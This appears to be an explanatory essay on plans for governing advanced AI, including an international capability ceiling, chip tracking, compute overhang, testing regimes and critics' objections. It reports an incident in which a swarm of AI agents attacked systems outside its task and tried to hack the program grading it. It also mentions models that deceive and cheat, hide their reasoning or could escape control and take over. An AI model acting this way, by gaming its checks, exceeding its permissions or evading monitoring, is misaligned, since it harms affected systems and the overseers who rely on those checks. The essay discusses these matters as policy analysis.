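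In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the Consortium stops raising the ceiling on AI capability. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment, and the plan relies on confining and closely monitoring them until people have good reason to trust them. Kokotajlo thinks a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. Alexander mentions about ten years of such work. The scenario has only five years between the pause and the handover, so his figure fits only if it includes work by the weaker AIs of the early 2030s.

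Around 2040, if people are very sure by then that the AIs are aligned, governments would hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for somebody attempting a coup. Humans could no longer shut the whole system down. In the story, the move to superintelligence begins soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is mostly for the narrative. If the AIs advised waiting until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should wait.

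### Untraced chips and the limit on delay

Waiting that long would be much riskier before the handover, because China might have hidden the 1.5% of chips that nobody has found and be using them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. Alexander reports that, by the group's calculations, this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave China a decisive advantage. The agreement has to achieve its purpose before then.

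The length of that period depends on how much a shortage of chips slows a project. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson cites the group's rule of thumb that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) By this rule, a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's compute, about a 67th of the total, would go about 19 times slower than a project that used all of it, so an explosion that took one year would take 19 years. But no company has all the world's compute. Compared with a company that has a fifth of it, the hidden project would be only about six times slower, and one year would become six. The group's "more than a decade" therefore seems reasonable, but a different assumption about who is racing could roughly halve it.

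By the same rule, finding two-thirds of the missing chips would roughly double the time available, so the search for hidden chips is one of the most valuable parts of the plan.

A hidden project can eventually overtake the legitimate ones, however small its share of the world's computing power becomes, because they have promised to stay below the ceiling and it has not. The scenario implies that the world has about 280 million H100-equivalents at the start of the deal and 60 billion by 2034, so a hidden stock that began as 1.5% of the total would by then be about 0.007%. Once the hidden project reached the ceiling, the members would have to raise it before they were ready or let the project pass them. Published research brings that moment closer, because the hidden project can read it too. This is another reason to get progress from larger computers, which a hidden project could not copy.

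According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. An indefinite pause is hard to reconcile with a limit of about a decade, unless inspectors keep finding the hidden chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for less than half of those chips. Even the highest figure is under 0.6% of the 280 million H100-equivalents in the scenario, so past smuggling would fit within Plan A's allowance. But a government that expected the deal might smuggle more. *Diversion and resale* estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without giving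 the United States clear evidence.

Alexander also says that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under inspection. Tracing 98.5% of the world's chips would not guarantee this. Davidson puts China's share of compute before the deal at 8%, so if all of the missing 1.5% were Chinese, China would be hiding nearly a fifth of its chips. The time limit would be the same, because it depends on how many chips the project has, not on their share of China's total. But an American president might find a hidden fifth of China's chips much harder to accept than a hidden 1.5%.

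### Other reasons not to wait, and the rival plans

In Plan A, the biggest worry about going too slowly is that the agreement would fall apart. Alexander points to the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades. The war in Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, and the last of the treaties expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander concludes that a deal on AI should finish its work within a decade or two. The record seems mixed, since a treaty that lasted as long as START would give Plan A more time than it needs.

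Better chips and algorithms would eventually let somebody train a dangerous AI on a university department's computers, and inspections under either Plan A or a ban would then no longer work. Alexander thinks preventing this entirely could take authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

He adds that advanced AI might help prevent nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, a possibility the main scenario leaves out. A long delay would leave people exposed to those dangers for longer, and at some point the extra danger would outweigh the gains from further alignment research. He guesses that this point is decades away, somewhat later than the other limits.

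The paper also compares Plan A with faster alternatives. Under Plan B, the United States would sabotage China's AI programme and use the extra lead to work on safety. Under Plan C, the leading American developer would give up part of its lead to work on safety. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety, and the paper describes it as the default.

The letters come from Greenblatt (2025), who ranked plans by how much time they would provide: ten years under Plan A, one to three under Plan B, and two to nine months under Plan C. For the new versions, Eli Lifland, another author, estimated the time between AI automating coding and AI being able to take over at about six years under Plan A, two or three under Plan B, and about one under both C and D. He also estimated that Plan A would provide a million years of safety researchers' work, and Plan D 200.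 Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers, but either of the last two could be wrong by a factor of a hundred and Plan A would still provide more.

### Research transparency

Ajeya Cotra helped run a study of AI companies for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. She argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that total research transparency would have made that work far easier. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part in the study, which assessed the risk that they would lose control of their AIs. METR had to justify each piece of information it wanted to publish by showing how it bore on that risk, so it had to choose its questions before anyone knew what would matter. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form people could not read, but it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail.

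A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could remove whatever they liked. For months only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. When outside experts saw it, they quickly raised points the group had missed.

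Under total transparency, outsiders could examine everything from the start and debate it in public. Rules would also be easier to enforce. For example, many companies say they try not to put "too much" training pressure on their models' written reasoning, because that could teach the models to hide what they are doing. Nobody can define "too much" precisely, but researchers at rival companies would recognize it and have every reason to say so. They would also be more likely to notice if a company had secretly trained a model to be loyal to its executives.

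Cotra admits that this is a lot to ask. Some of the world's most powerful companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She thinks the world will probably have to settle for outside auditors with more limited access, and METR is trying to figure out how that could work.

Her argument is strongest where nobody yet knows what rules to write, as in most of alignment. But it doesn't show that everyone needs to see everything. Auditors with full access and a right to publish their conclusions could find many of the same problems without giving every new algorithm to a hidden project. There would be fewer people checking, though, and companies would have more opportunity to pressure them.

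### Compute overhang

Plan A lets the world's computing power grow enormously while restricting how people may use it. Davidson calls the result "dry tinder". If the deal failed, developers could turn all those chips to AI research at once, and the race would be far faster than the one the deal had stopped.

He estimates that compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the group's rule of thumb, an intelligence explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. One that would originally have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Anyone who cheated could also start using all the published algorithms that the Consortium had banned. Many more companies and countries would be able to try, and each would be tempted to go first for fear that another might.

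How much this matters depends on how dangerous the original race was. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. If the risk were only 10%, because a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, Plan A might create the danger it is supposed to avoid. However, researchers should know much more about alignment in 2040 than in 2030, so a faster explosion would not necessarily be deadlier.

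The paper's answer to this problem is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of the Chinese army, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the other country. If either side broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the violator's data centres with few deaths.

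Davidson doubts that inspectors would detect a violation quickly enough, since a delay of a few days could be fatal. He also doubts that the other country could destroy everything before the cheat copied its models elsewhere. But he worries most that the other country would choose not to punish the cheat at all. Nuclear deterrence works because each country holds back for fear of retaliation, but here the same fear would discourage a country from enforcing the deal. If the United States broke the deal and China destroyed the American data centres, China would lose its own in retaliation. Each country would still have some older chips in storage, but the American lead in chips would grow from about twofold to about tenfold. The destruction would also have to include chip factories and robots, or the cheat could soon rebuild. By the late 2030s, that would mean destroying most of the physical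 economy.

One fix Davidson suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would mean trusting AI with a momentous military decision, although the plan otherwise delays such trust until about 2040.

His other suggestion seems more promising. Governments could ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. This would create much less overhang, but it could make AI reasoning harder to check. Developers with plenty of compute can use large models that reason in readable text, whereas those with less might need smaller models that reason in a private numerical code. Better software is also more likely than hardware to leak to hidden projects. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer and suspects the authors are too. He leans towards beginning with software because governments could still build data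 centres later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones they already had.

Davidson also worries that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and algorithms, making it more likely to win if the race restarted. He fears that a Chinese victory would put the whole world under one dictator. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of a global dictatorship, and he calls its basic logic sound.

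### Settling disputes

Even if both governments wanted to keep the deal, they would disagree about what to ban. The AI Futures Project imagines one such dispute in 2031, when a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but it frightens their American counterparts, whose safety checks only work if a model stays the same after they have studied it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after a heated negotiation Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too. In general, the Consortium bans whatever a majority of countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

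The LessWrong critic thinks Plan A lacks a major part of the deal, a procedure for settling disputes. International agreements normally include one, as the World Trade Organization does, so that the stronger party doesn't simply get its way. Plan A explains in detail how each country could wreck the other's economy, but says very little about what they would do before resorting to that. The critic suggests that this could lead to repeated standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

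A violation would also be less clear than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because governments would be relying on AI experts, who often disagree. A country might even destroy its rival's data centres for unrelated reasons, perhaps because it depended on AI less and expected to come out ahead. The critic expects leaders to refuse to trade an uncertain danger for a concrete new one.

Kokotajlo answered that the authors had debated how much structure to include and thought they had chosen well. He said that even a loose arrangement, with open research, the threat of destruction and case-by-case bargaining, would be much better than the present situation, and he invited the critic to propose something better. This is a fair defence of Plan A as a description of a better world, but a weaker defence of it as a treaty, because negotiators would ask almost immediately how disputes would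 be settled. The critic suspects the authors left out a procedure for settling disputes because any rule that suited Washington would be unacceptable to Beijing.

The critic also objects to the surveillance, because governments would have physical access to almost everything people asked an AI to do, at a time when most work and politics ran through AI. The plan allows some private use in which companies keep no records, but limits it to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Up to 100 million could run with partial privacy protection, and up to 100 billion with none. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, answers a related complaint, that tracking chips would create a "global panopticon". But the critic mainly objects to governments being able to read what people type into an AI, which knowing a chip's location doesn't let them do.

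Kokotajlo thinks surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He said Plan A would still work if it allowed far more private use and dropped its ban on releasing the weights of advanced models. Another reader replied that the governments in charge could always adopt the plan without the privacy protections, and would have every reason to. Kokotajlo agreed that AI tends to concentrate power, but argued that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be much less bad than a single global dictator.

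## The case for building on and adding safeguards as dangers appear

Many people who take the dangers of AI seriously want to keep building it and add rules and safeguards as particular dangers appear, rather than shut it down or make a deal like Plan A. They think that rules written too early tend to address the wrong problems, and that people learn to make a technology safe mainly by building and using it.

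Two groups hold this view for different reasons. Several heads of AI companies expect superintelligence soon and believe they can build it safely if governments impose sensible rules. Others, mostly academics, journalists and policy researchers, doubt that superintelligence is near or that it would be close to all-powerful. They are more afraid of what governments and companies might do in the name of controlling it.

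### Testing AI models like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that nobody knew enough in 2023 and 2024 to regulate AI well. People could already see that AI might one day act against its makers or help somebody build a biological weapon, but they didn't know what form these dangers would take or how to test for them.

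Anthropic had learned from its own voluntary safety policy how hard it is to set the right requirements in advance. Amodei writes that requirements that hardly matter can end up taking 95% of a company's compliance work, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Laws are harder to change than company policies, so Anthropic supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, which would provide evidence to guide stricter rules later.

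By June he thought the evidence had arrived, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a leading model could endanger banks and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks. He thought biological dangers might soon follow. He proposed binding rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

Under this proposal, an independent tester would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If a model failed, the government could block its release, but only because of one of those four dangers. This limit should make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked. Developers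 would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

Amodei accepts that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, perhaps fairly soon, and that governments might then need harsher measures. But he writes, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." Governments should write rules for the dangers they can see and prepare to respond faster to new ones.

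The comparison with aviation suits today's models better than the ones Amodei expects. Regulators can certify an aircraft because engineers understand flight and investigators have learned from a century of crashes, none of which threatened everyone. Scher and colleagues think regulators have no comparable way to tell whether a superintelligence is safe, and Amodei thinks "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" may be only a year or two away.

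The June proposal also has a gap that aviation rules don't, because the government's power would apply only when a company wanted to release a model. An aircraft in its hangar is harmless, so regulators only need to control which ones fly. But a developer could keep a dangerous model in-house and use it to build the next one. Amodei's testers would check whether a model could do this, but the government couldn't act on the result unless the company wanted to release the model.

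Amodei also mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't tell what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. He uses it to explain why early regulation is difficult, but it is at least as good an argument against waiting.

### Whether developers can slow down

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to enforce an agreement with them. He thought only a "slight moderation" in AI development was realistic. Democracies could deny their rivals chips and chipmaking machines for a few years, then use some of the resulting lead time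 to build AI more carefully.

He seems surer of this than the evidence allows. In the same essay, he criticises people who think AI will inevitably seek power for mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. His own argument against slowing down has much the same weakness, because he infers from incentives how governments would behave in a situation that has never arisen. Governments would probably behave differently if they had clearer evidence of danger.

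Amodei's alternative also undercuts his point about enforcement. He wants to keep advanced chips away from China, and he writes that export controls "appear to mostly just work". If governments can control where chips go well enough to hold China back, they have at least part of what they would need to enforce a mutual slowdown. The rest is harder because inspectors would have to see inside data centres on both sides, which is a reason to doubt a deal but doesn't show that one is impossible.

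By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading its work.

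The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in harm. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can verify them.

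He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn a great deal from them, and he believes that even an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues want a far longer pause, mostly because they think alignment is harder than he does.

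In November's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but insisted that developers slow down. He outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, which would begin to close the gap in his June proposal. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

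A supporter of the incremental approach can point to these essays as an example of it working. A survivable failure occurred, and the head of a leading company changed his mind. But the essays also show how little time the approach may leave. In June, Amodei warned against getting ahead of ourselves, and three months later he feared a disaster within a year. Yet by his own account Congress can take several years to act. If governments wait for evidence, it has to come before the danger by at least as long as it takes to pass and enforce a law. The approach therefore depends heavily on what governments prepare beforehand. Plan A, for instance, would have inspectors find the world's AI chips years before anyone needed to switch them off.

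### OpenAI's proposed limits

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing a limit.

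Altman and Brockman don't think alignment would be enough without such limits, because humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

This is broadly a capability ceiling like Plan A's, differing mainly in who would run it. Plan A relies on two governments that inspect each other's data centres, while OpenAI's leaders name no outside inspector or government overseer.

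A ceiling on model capability requires a way to measure capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces the main passages in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first main stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as unsure of the next fragment of text as someone choosing between two equally likely options. A lower number means better prediction. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

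OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. The models' loss on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 at around the time they began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Because such a small change in loss came with a large change in ability, developers would have to set any limit on loss quite precisely.

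As algorithms improved, the compute limits in Scher and colleagues' treaty would become looser, but a limit on perplexity would not, because perplexity measures what the training achieved. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to compute for roughly this reason but was not sure it was the right measure.

Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But he thinks loss would make a poor limit by itself, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on an index of overall capability and o1 scores 142.5 because of what OpenAI did after pretraining.

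A limit on loss would thus encourage developers to shift effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He also considers the measure easy to game. Because each company tests its models on its own code, nobody can compare one company's figure with another's.

These objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's actual suggestion, which combined loss with other measurements and let each company apply it separately. If each company only has to stop at its own limit, their scales needn't match. However, companies then could not tell whether they had stopped at roughly the same level, and a company that suspects it is the only one holding back is unlikely to do so for long.

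### What some developers concede

Some developers who favour building on grant that a better world would do things differently. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the values and character it wants its models to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably approach advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally. Anthropic describes its strategy as a bet that taking part in AI development and trying to shape it is better than abstaining.

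So Anthropic accepts something close to the benchmark that its critics use against it, but denies that the benchmark determines what one company should do when the world falls short of it. Hassabis took a similar position at Davos, saying he thought he would support a pause if the other companies joined.

In his 2025 essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic that year, describes more exactly what the wiser civilization would have and ours lacks. He distinguishes three abilities. Safety progress is a civilization's ability to develop more capable AI safely, capability restraint is its ability to hold back AI development when safety requires it, and risk evaluation is its ability to tell how dangerous a given step would be.

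Suppose a company plans to train a model that would escape its control. With enough safety progress, the company could find a way to train it safely. If it hadn't found one, good risk evaluation would let it recognize the danger. It would still need the restraint to cancel the training run, and its competitors would need the same restraint. If they went ahead, the first company's caution would only have delayed the danger a little.

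Restraint, safety progress and risk evaluation can partly make up for one another. A civilization that could hold back AI development for fifty years would not need to solve alignment quickly, but the less it can hold back, the more the AI race limits the time it has. MIRI's leaders expect safety progress to be far too slow, so they would rely almost entirely on restraint. Developers have mostly relied on safety progress and risk evaluation, hoping the evidence would make restraint possible if it became necessary. In his essays from the autumn, Amodei asks for some of that restraint now.

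Carlsmith's distinction also shows why more alignment research can't fully replace the ability to stop. Even excellent researchers may conclude that the next model is unsafe, and that conclusion is useful only if someone can act on it.

### AI as a normal technology

The other version of the incremental approach starts from a different picture of AI, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think its effects will probably spread over decades. They still consider it important, and compare it with electricity and the internet.

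Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Products and adoption can lag behind methods. Factory owners could buy electric motors long before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their factories and change how people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be slow to hand important decisions to AI too, especially where mistakes could kill people.

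Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence brings power as easily as people who fear superintelligence suppose. Humans owe their power largely to technology, and they can use AI to increase it. The two predict, for example, that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance and other people's resistance limit what anyone can do in these areas, however clever.

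Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, had a similar reaction to Plan A. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, Lee describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence" and people like him who don't. Each side finds the other's intuition so strange that it can hardly believe the other is serious. A reader of the same article, who installs AI systems for a living, gave a more practical reason for doubt. Before a company can use AI for real work, somebody has to sort out legal liability, purchasing rules and knowledge that nobody wrote down. The reader thought better models had so far increased the number of people needed for this work.

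This is a good argument against expecting most jobs to disappear within a few years. It is weaker against the dangers that worry Amodei most, because AI companies face few of these obstacles when they use AI in their own research. An intelligence explosion could begin inside one of them while hospitals were still negotiating contracts. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also didn't have to wait for anyone to adopt them.

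Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. They would put many defences where attacks land and rely less on safeguards in the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but the recipient's email provider may be able to recognise the fraud. Such defences also help against human criminals, so people can adopt them without first settling the argument about superintelligence.

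They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands. They doubt that governments could enforce such a restriction for long as the cost of building AI fell. Even if it worked, a small number of companies or agencies would gain great power, and a flaw in one widely used model would affect everybody who depended on it. If AI is a normal technology, its worst effects will probably include inequality and abuse of power, as with earlier technologies. Measures meant to prevent a takeover by superintelligence would then make these problems worse.

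Ramez Naam, a writer whom Mowshowitz also quotes, goes further and calls Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism". He accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarian rule, but thinks its restrictions violate at least the spirit of American constitutional protections for speech and privacy. Mowshowitz replies that critics like Naam compare these restrictions with a world where nobody restricts AI and nothing goes badly wrong. A fairer comparison might be with the emergency powers governments would claim after an AI-assisted pandemic.

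Controlling AI probably wouldn't require controlling everyone's devices for now, though some of the fears about control rest on the assumption that it would. According to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, training one leading model on ordinary hardware would take roughly 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. The largest successful training run spread over many places has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised AI chips. So governments could regulate those chips and leave ordinary computers alone, at least until algorithms improve a good deal.

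Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure how powerful AI will become and how soon, and his view of Plan A depends on the answer. He would oppose the plan if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, but would be closer to supporting it if he were confident that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. In that case, he thinks, the plan might be naive but every other option would be "naive squared". He adds that people who fear concentrated power ought to fear superintelligence for the same reason.

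Buterin suggests agreeing in advance on what would count as a warning. Both sides might name events such as an extreme pandemic or unemployment above 25%, and agree that if enough of these happened within a set period, everyone would be much more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect the events to happen, and worriers because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement, and why anyone would honour it, when people have already passed many supposed red lines with little hesitation.

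That is a fair worry, but the suggestion would still be better than an open-ended promise to respond when the evidence is clear. It is harder to choose events that would come early enough. By the time unemployment reached 25%, AI might already be far more capable than governments were prepared for.

### Krier's objections to Plan A

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, has made the most extensive criticism of Plan A from this side. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes him at length and answers his nine objections.

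Krier distrusts any grand plan drawn up in advance. He argues that government strategies usually keep options open, whereas Plan A fixes too much beforehand and leaves little room for trial and error. He would rather muddle through, as societies generally have, and take special precautions only against a narrow set of dangers such as engineered diseases. The authors reply that Plan A gives people about ten more years to muddle through. In a race, developers might have only a few months to try out alignment methods before they had to trust their AIs.

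The reply is convincing if it is right about how fast the race would be, but it does less to answer Krier's worry about the plan's own rules. As one reader pointed out, forcing developers to publish their research would be a very big change to make at the outset. It would also be hard to undo, so someone could reasonably argue that the rule commits people to too much.

Krier also argues that people have learned about AI safety by building AI, and that we would know much less if developers had paused at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The authors answer this well by proposing that developers continue until AI is about as capable as people can control, and then pause. They agree with him and Amodei that an early pause would have taught researchers little.

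Krier's most serious objection is that Plan A would give governments tools for repression. Monitoring devices in data centres would detect a country breaking the deal, but would do little to stop a government from abusing its powers. Plan A's defence is that the American government can already look inside data centres if it wants to, and can direct companies through emergency laws or block their models through export controls. The plan would let the public and foreign governments see more of what Washington sees.

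This reply only partly succeeds. Sharing information more widely should make some abuses harder, and a secret decision to block a model is worse than an open one. But as another reader observed, a government that uses such powers today spends political capital and may lose in court. Permanent monitoring equipment would make interference easier. One author, apparently Thomas Larsen, later conceded that Plan A would increase governments' involvement in AI, which is a drawback for anyone who expects them to act badly.

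Krier's earlier work suggests that weak government is dangerous too. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that free societies depend on a balance between state power and citizens' liberty. AGI could upset that balance by giving the state overwhelming powers of surveillance and control, or by leaving the state unable to keep up with private groups that have AGI, so that it loses its legitimacy. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously needs to explain how to prevent the second, and it isn't obvious that muddling through would prevent it.

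Krier thinks the authors imagine superintelligence as a "Sand God", a single being with drives of its own. He prefers the view of Eric Drexler, a researcher who has argued that very capable AI need not be one unified agent. The authors reply that their scenario contains many AIs with different goals, and that they expect rapid but smooth progress over months or years rather than a sudden leap. Krier does misdescribe their position on these points.

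They are less persuasive when they say that researchers at AI companies also talk about models' motivations. Such language is useful today, but that doesn't prove that a future system must have lasting aims of its own. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence for their view, because a swarm of agents that people were using as tools pursued targets nobody had given it.

**Publishing research.** Krier objects that forced publication would discourage companies from inventing new algorithms. He also says that using a capability ceiling to spread AI is like using rent control to increase the housing supply. Discouraging new algorithms is part of the proposal's stated purpose. That answers the objection for readers who want slower progress, but it confirms that the policy has the drawback Krier describes.

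The authors also claim that publishing an AI's code and training data would help outsiders check it more than publishing its weights would. A reader with experience of such checks disagreed, saying that researchers have more established techniques for examining weights, especially for detecting whether a model cheats on its tasks. One author then admitted that the argument was somewhat misleading. Under Plan A, most training data would sit in a private database that people could inspect only through other AIs. The author added that the plan doesn't depend on full publication and could work with weaker transparency.

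Krier calls the plan politically naive. He asks what would happen to Taiwan, and how the Chinese public could watch its regulators at work when the Chinese state doesn't operate that way. The authors dismiss most of this passage as name-calling and, without answering either question, repeat that China should want a deal because its present position is so bad.

They do admit they have no good version of one policy he mocks, a tax on AI persuasion. They have been franker about the politics elsewhere. Friedman writes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years at about 48%. Krier fears that the plan would turn a race between companies into a more dangerous one between states. The authors reply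 that the deal would give states the means to slow down together, but states would have those means only while the deal lasted.

The authors also accuse Krier of misrepresenting them, and in places he does. He suggests that they want a central planner for the world, although the remark he quotes is only that none exists. He treats Plan A as a form of nationalisation, although it leaves AI companies in private hands. But readers pointed out that several of the supposed misrepresentations are ordinary disagreements. One reader thought the authors' angry tone made Krier look better.

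Larsen, if he is the author in question, thinks nearly everything else follows from whether one believes in superintelligence. He expects vast numbers of AIs that think a hundred or a thousand times faster than people, and can't see how they could have only small effects. A reader replied that most people who make arguments like Krier's accept that AI may become extremely capable, but disagree about what it could then accomplish in the world. Krier himself says his doubts are about the form superintelligence would take and don't rule out its abilities. He therefore seems closer to Amodei on how capable AI may become, but closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on what to do about it.

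### Developers' interests

Amodei, Altman and Krier all work for companies that make money by building AI, and critics say their opinions follow from this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but denies that the leading company should set the pace for everyone. When Amodei called for slower progress in September, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. A coordinated slowdown usually benefits the leader. Amodei himself writes that it would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the American lead.

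Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong. The rules Amodei proposed in June would let a government block Anthropic's models. That would be a strange request if he cared only about profit, although large companies often cope with regulation better than small ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject drastic measures, and they work at a university, so self-interest in the industry doesn't explain their position.

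It does give outsiders a reason to distrust claims they can't check. When the head of an AI company says that stopping is impossible, stopping would cost him and his investors a great deal. He cites his competitors' behaviour as the obstacle, but that behaviour depends partly on his own. The problem is worse for OpenAI's limits, because the developers would agree on the limits themselves and then measure their own models on code that nobody else can see. Kaplan suggests using outside evaluators, who could report that a company had exceeded a limit but couldn't force it to comply without a law behind them.

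## What governments have done so far, set against these proposals

As of early December 2026, no government limits how capable an AI model may be or how quickly a developer may improve one. Most existing rules cover what developers must test or disclose, usually around a model's release. Internationally, there are a few declarations and a planned alert channel between Washington and Beijing, but no agreement that would slow AI development.

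### Spending and automated research

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is up to $740 billion, compared with the roughly $410 billion that the technology site Tom's Hardware counted for 2025. Much of this money, though not all, pays for the data centres and chips that will train the next few generations of AI models.

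In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intelligence explosion that worries the AI Futures Project would begin with something like that automated researcher.

No government caps spending on AI or restricts how much research developers may hand over to AI. MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A would both restrict automated research, and the treaty could also cap chip production. The incremental approach would require much less, and Narayanan and Kapoor might see nothing here to restrict. But Amodei, who heads a leading developer, has wanted legal limits on how fast AI improves itself since November, and current law doesn't go that far.

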